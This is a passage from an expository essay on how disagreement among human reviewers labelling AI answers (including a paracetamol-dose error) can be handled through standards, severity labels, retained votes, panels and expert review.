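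Muhumuza and colleagues argue that workers disagreed because their thresholds differed rather than because they read carelessly. Workers highlighted the words that justified their labels, and pairs who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is good evidence that they had read the posts, but it doesn't show whether they had different values or understood "hate speech" differently.

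Researchers can't tell from three votes per post whether workers made mistakes or really disagree. Suppose everyone would consider certain posts hateful, but each worker clicks "offensive" by mistake 15% of the time. Three workers will split on 3 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 38%, of these posts. They will also split on 38% if nobody makes mistakes but 15% of people firmly believe the posts are only offensive. More votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases unless researchers asked the same people again or knew something about them. DICES has 123 raters per conversation and records their age, gender, ethnicity and education, so researchers can at least compare groups.

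### Five remedies and the wrong dose

| Remedy | What happens to the paracetamol error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard set by a named authority | A rule that exceeding a safe dose is critical overrides the three votes for "minor" | Someone must write, update and defend the rules |
| Separate labels for verifiability and severity | Reviewers mark the remark as checkable, false and dangerous, whatever its relevance | Several judgments per claim |
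| Keeping every label | The record shows three votes for "minor" and two for "critical" | Several reviewers per claim |
| Predicting a chosen panel's verdict | A panel of pharmacists would probably say "critical", and a panel of typical users might not | Many labels from people with known backgrounds |
| Sending split cases to review | A pharmacist makes the decision | Expert time and delay |

A written standard works best for dangers that its writers can foresee. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful tweets, and reviewers can apply a rule about doses without sharing its writers' values. But a rule that every wrong dose is critical would include an answer that gives the paracetamol limit as 3 grams, which is wrong but rarely dangerous. A rule against exceeding the limit would miss advice to take paracetamol with a cold remedy that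 already contains it. The authority may also be mistaken, and reviewers who follow its rules consistently will repeat the mistake. If the authority is named, critics at least know where to direct their objections.

Separate labels for relevance and severity let the three reviewers mark the remark as irrelevant to the question and still dangerous. This resolves the disagreement if they voted "minor" only because the form had one box. If they expect no harm, the disagreement remains but is visible in the severity label. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and predict that people would disagree less. A scale would show when two people are only one step apart, though someone must still decide which step triggers action. It may not reduce disagreement much, since annotators in the COVID-19 pilot also used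 a five-step scale and often disagreed about harm.

If developers keep every vote, they can choose that trigger later and set it differently for different subjects. They might treat a medical error as critical when at least two of five reviewers say so. If each reviewer independently calls 5% of harmless errors critical, this rule produces false alarms on about 2% of them, compared with 23% if one vote were enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving disagreement raises costs, but publishing votes already collected adds little. HelpSteer2, for instance, first included only average scores and added the individual ratings later.

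Keeping each reviewer's vote can't help if nobody on the panel recognises the danger. If one reviewer in five knows that 8 grams is dangerous, a panel of three will have nobody who knows this 51% of the time. A larger panel is more likely to include someone who does, but hiring a specialist usually costs less.

Developers could instead choose whose judgment counts. In jury learning, as Muhumuza and colleagues describe it, software models every annotator and the system's user decides how much weight each demographic group gets, which makes the choice of values a visible setting. The method requires information about annotators that HateXplain doesn't include, so the researchers couldn't test it there. It may also predict poorly in unusual cases. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using group patterns to predict what an individual will decide. According to Xu and colleagues, major developers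 have reported almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds since 2022, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whose views a system already reflects.

Oesterling and colleagues propose a simpler way to include minorities by adding each group's distinctive rules to those of the majority. Their rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, so every added group increases the number of flagged answers. That may be acceptable for drug doses, but it would make a chatbot very cautious about politics.

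Sending split cases to experts focuses their time on doubtful labels, but there may be too many such cases to review. If reviewers disagreed as often as the crowd workers in HateXplain did, nearly half of all cases would need review. Developers could send only the split cases in which at least one person votes "critical". Experts would then never see an error that everyone calls minor, so it would be sensible to send them a random sample of unanimous cases too. Using a model's uncertainty to choose cases is riskier, because the model trained on majority labels was often confident when it was wrong.

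The best way to handle the paracetamol error is probably to combine several methods. A rule about unsafe doses would settle this case immediately. Severity labels and individual votes would address dangers the rule doesn't cover, and an expert would review any disagreement among annotators in which at least one sees serious harm.

### Making one decision and recording the dissent

The main objection to keeping several labels is that oversight must end in a decision. A monitor has to block an answer or let it through, and a developer has to release a model or hold it back. On this view, recording that reviewers disagreed only postpones the choice, and a person who must act in seconds can't wait for a panel to decide.

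Someone does have to choose a rule for turning votes into action, but majority vote is often a bad rule for rare dangers. If letting a dangerous answer through is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer should block any answer whose chance of being dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Under majority vote, an answer is blocked only if more than half the reviewers see a danger. The share of reviewers who see one isn't the chance of harm, particularly if they disagree about values, but a split vote is a reason to estimate that chance more carefully. A developer can also decide in advance what to do while a case is under review, such as withholding the remark about paracetamol and showing the rest of the answer.

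A developer can make one decision and still record the dissent, as courts do. Xu and colleagues draw this comparison and suggest that AI systems could document and explain the different views alongside the outcome. They also mention an experiment in which a language model drafted statements to help small groups find common ground on divisive political issues. This method might help developers write a standard, but it would be too slow for judging individual answers.

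Dissenting judges give reasons that later courts can use, and reviewers could do the same. A developer learns little from a lone "critical" in a spreadsheet, but a note that 8 grams of paracetamol can damage the liver could change the other reviewers' minds or lead to a new rule. Asking for a sentence of explanation only when reviewers disagree would limit the extra work. If a similar remark later harms a user, the developer can find the earlier warnings and check whether other answers were handled the same way.
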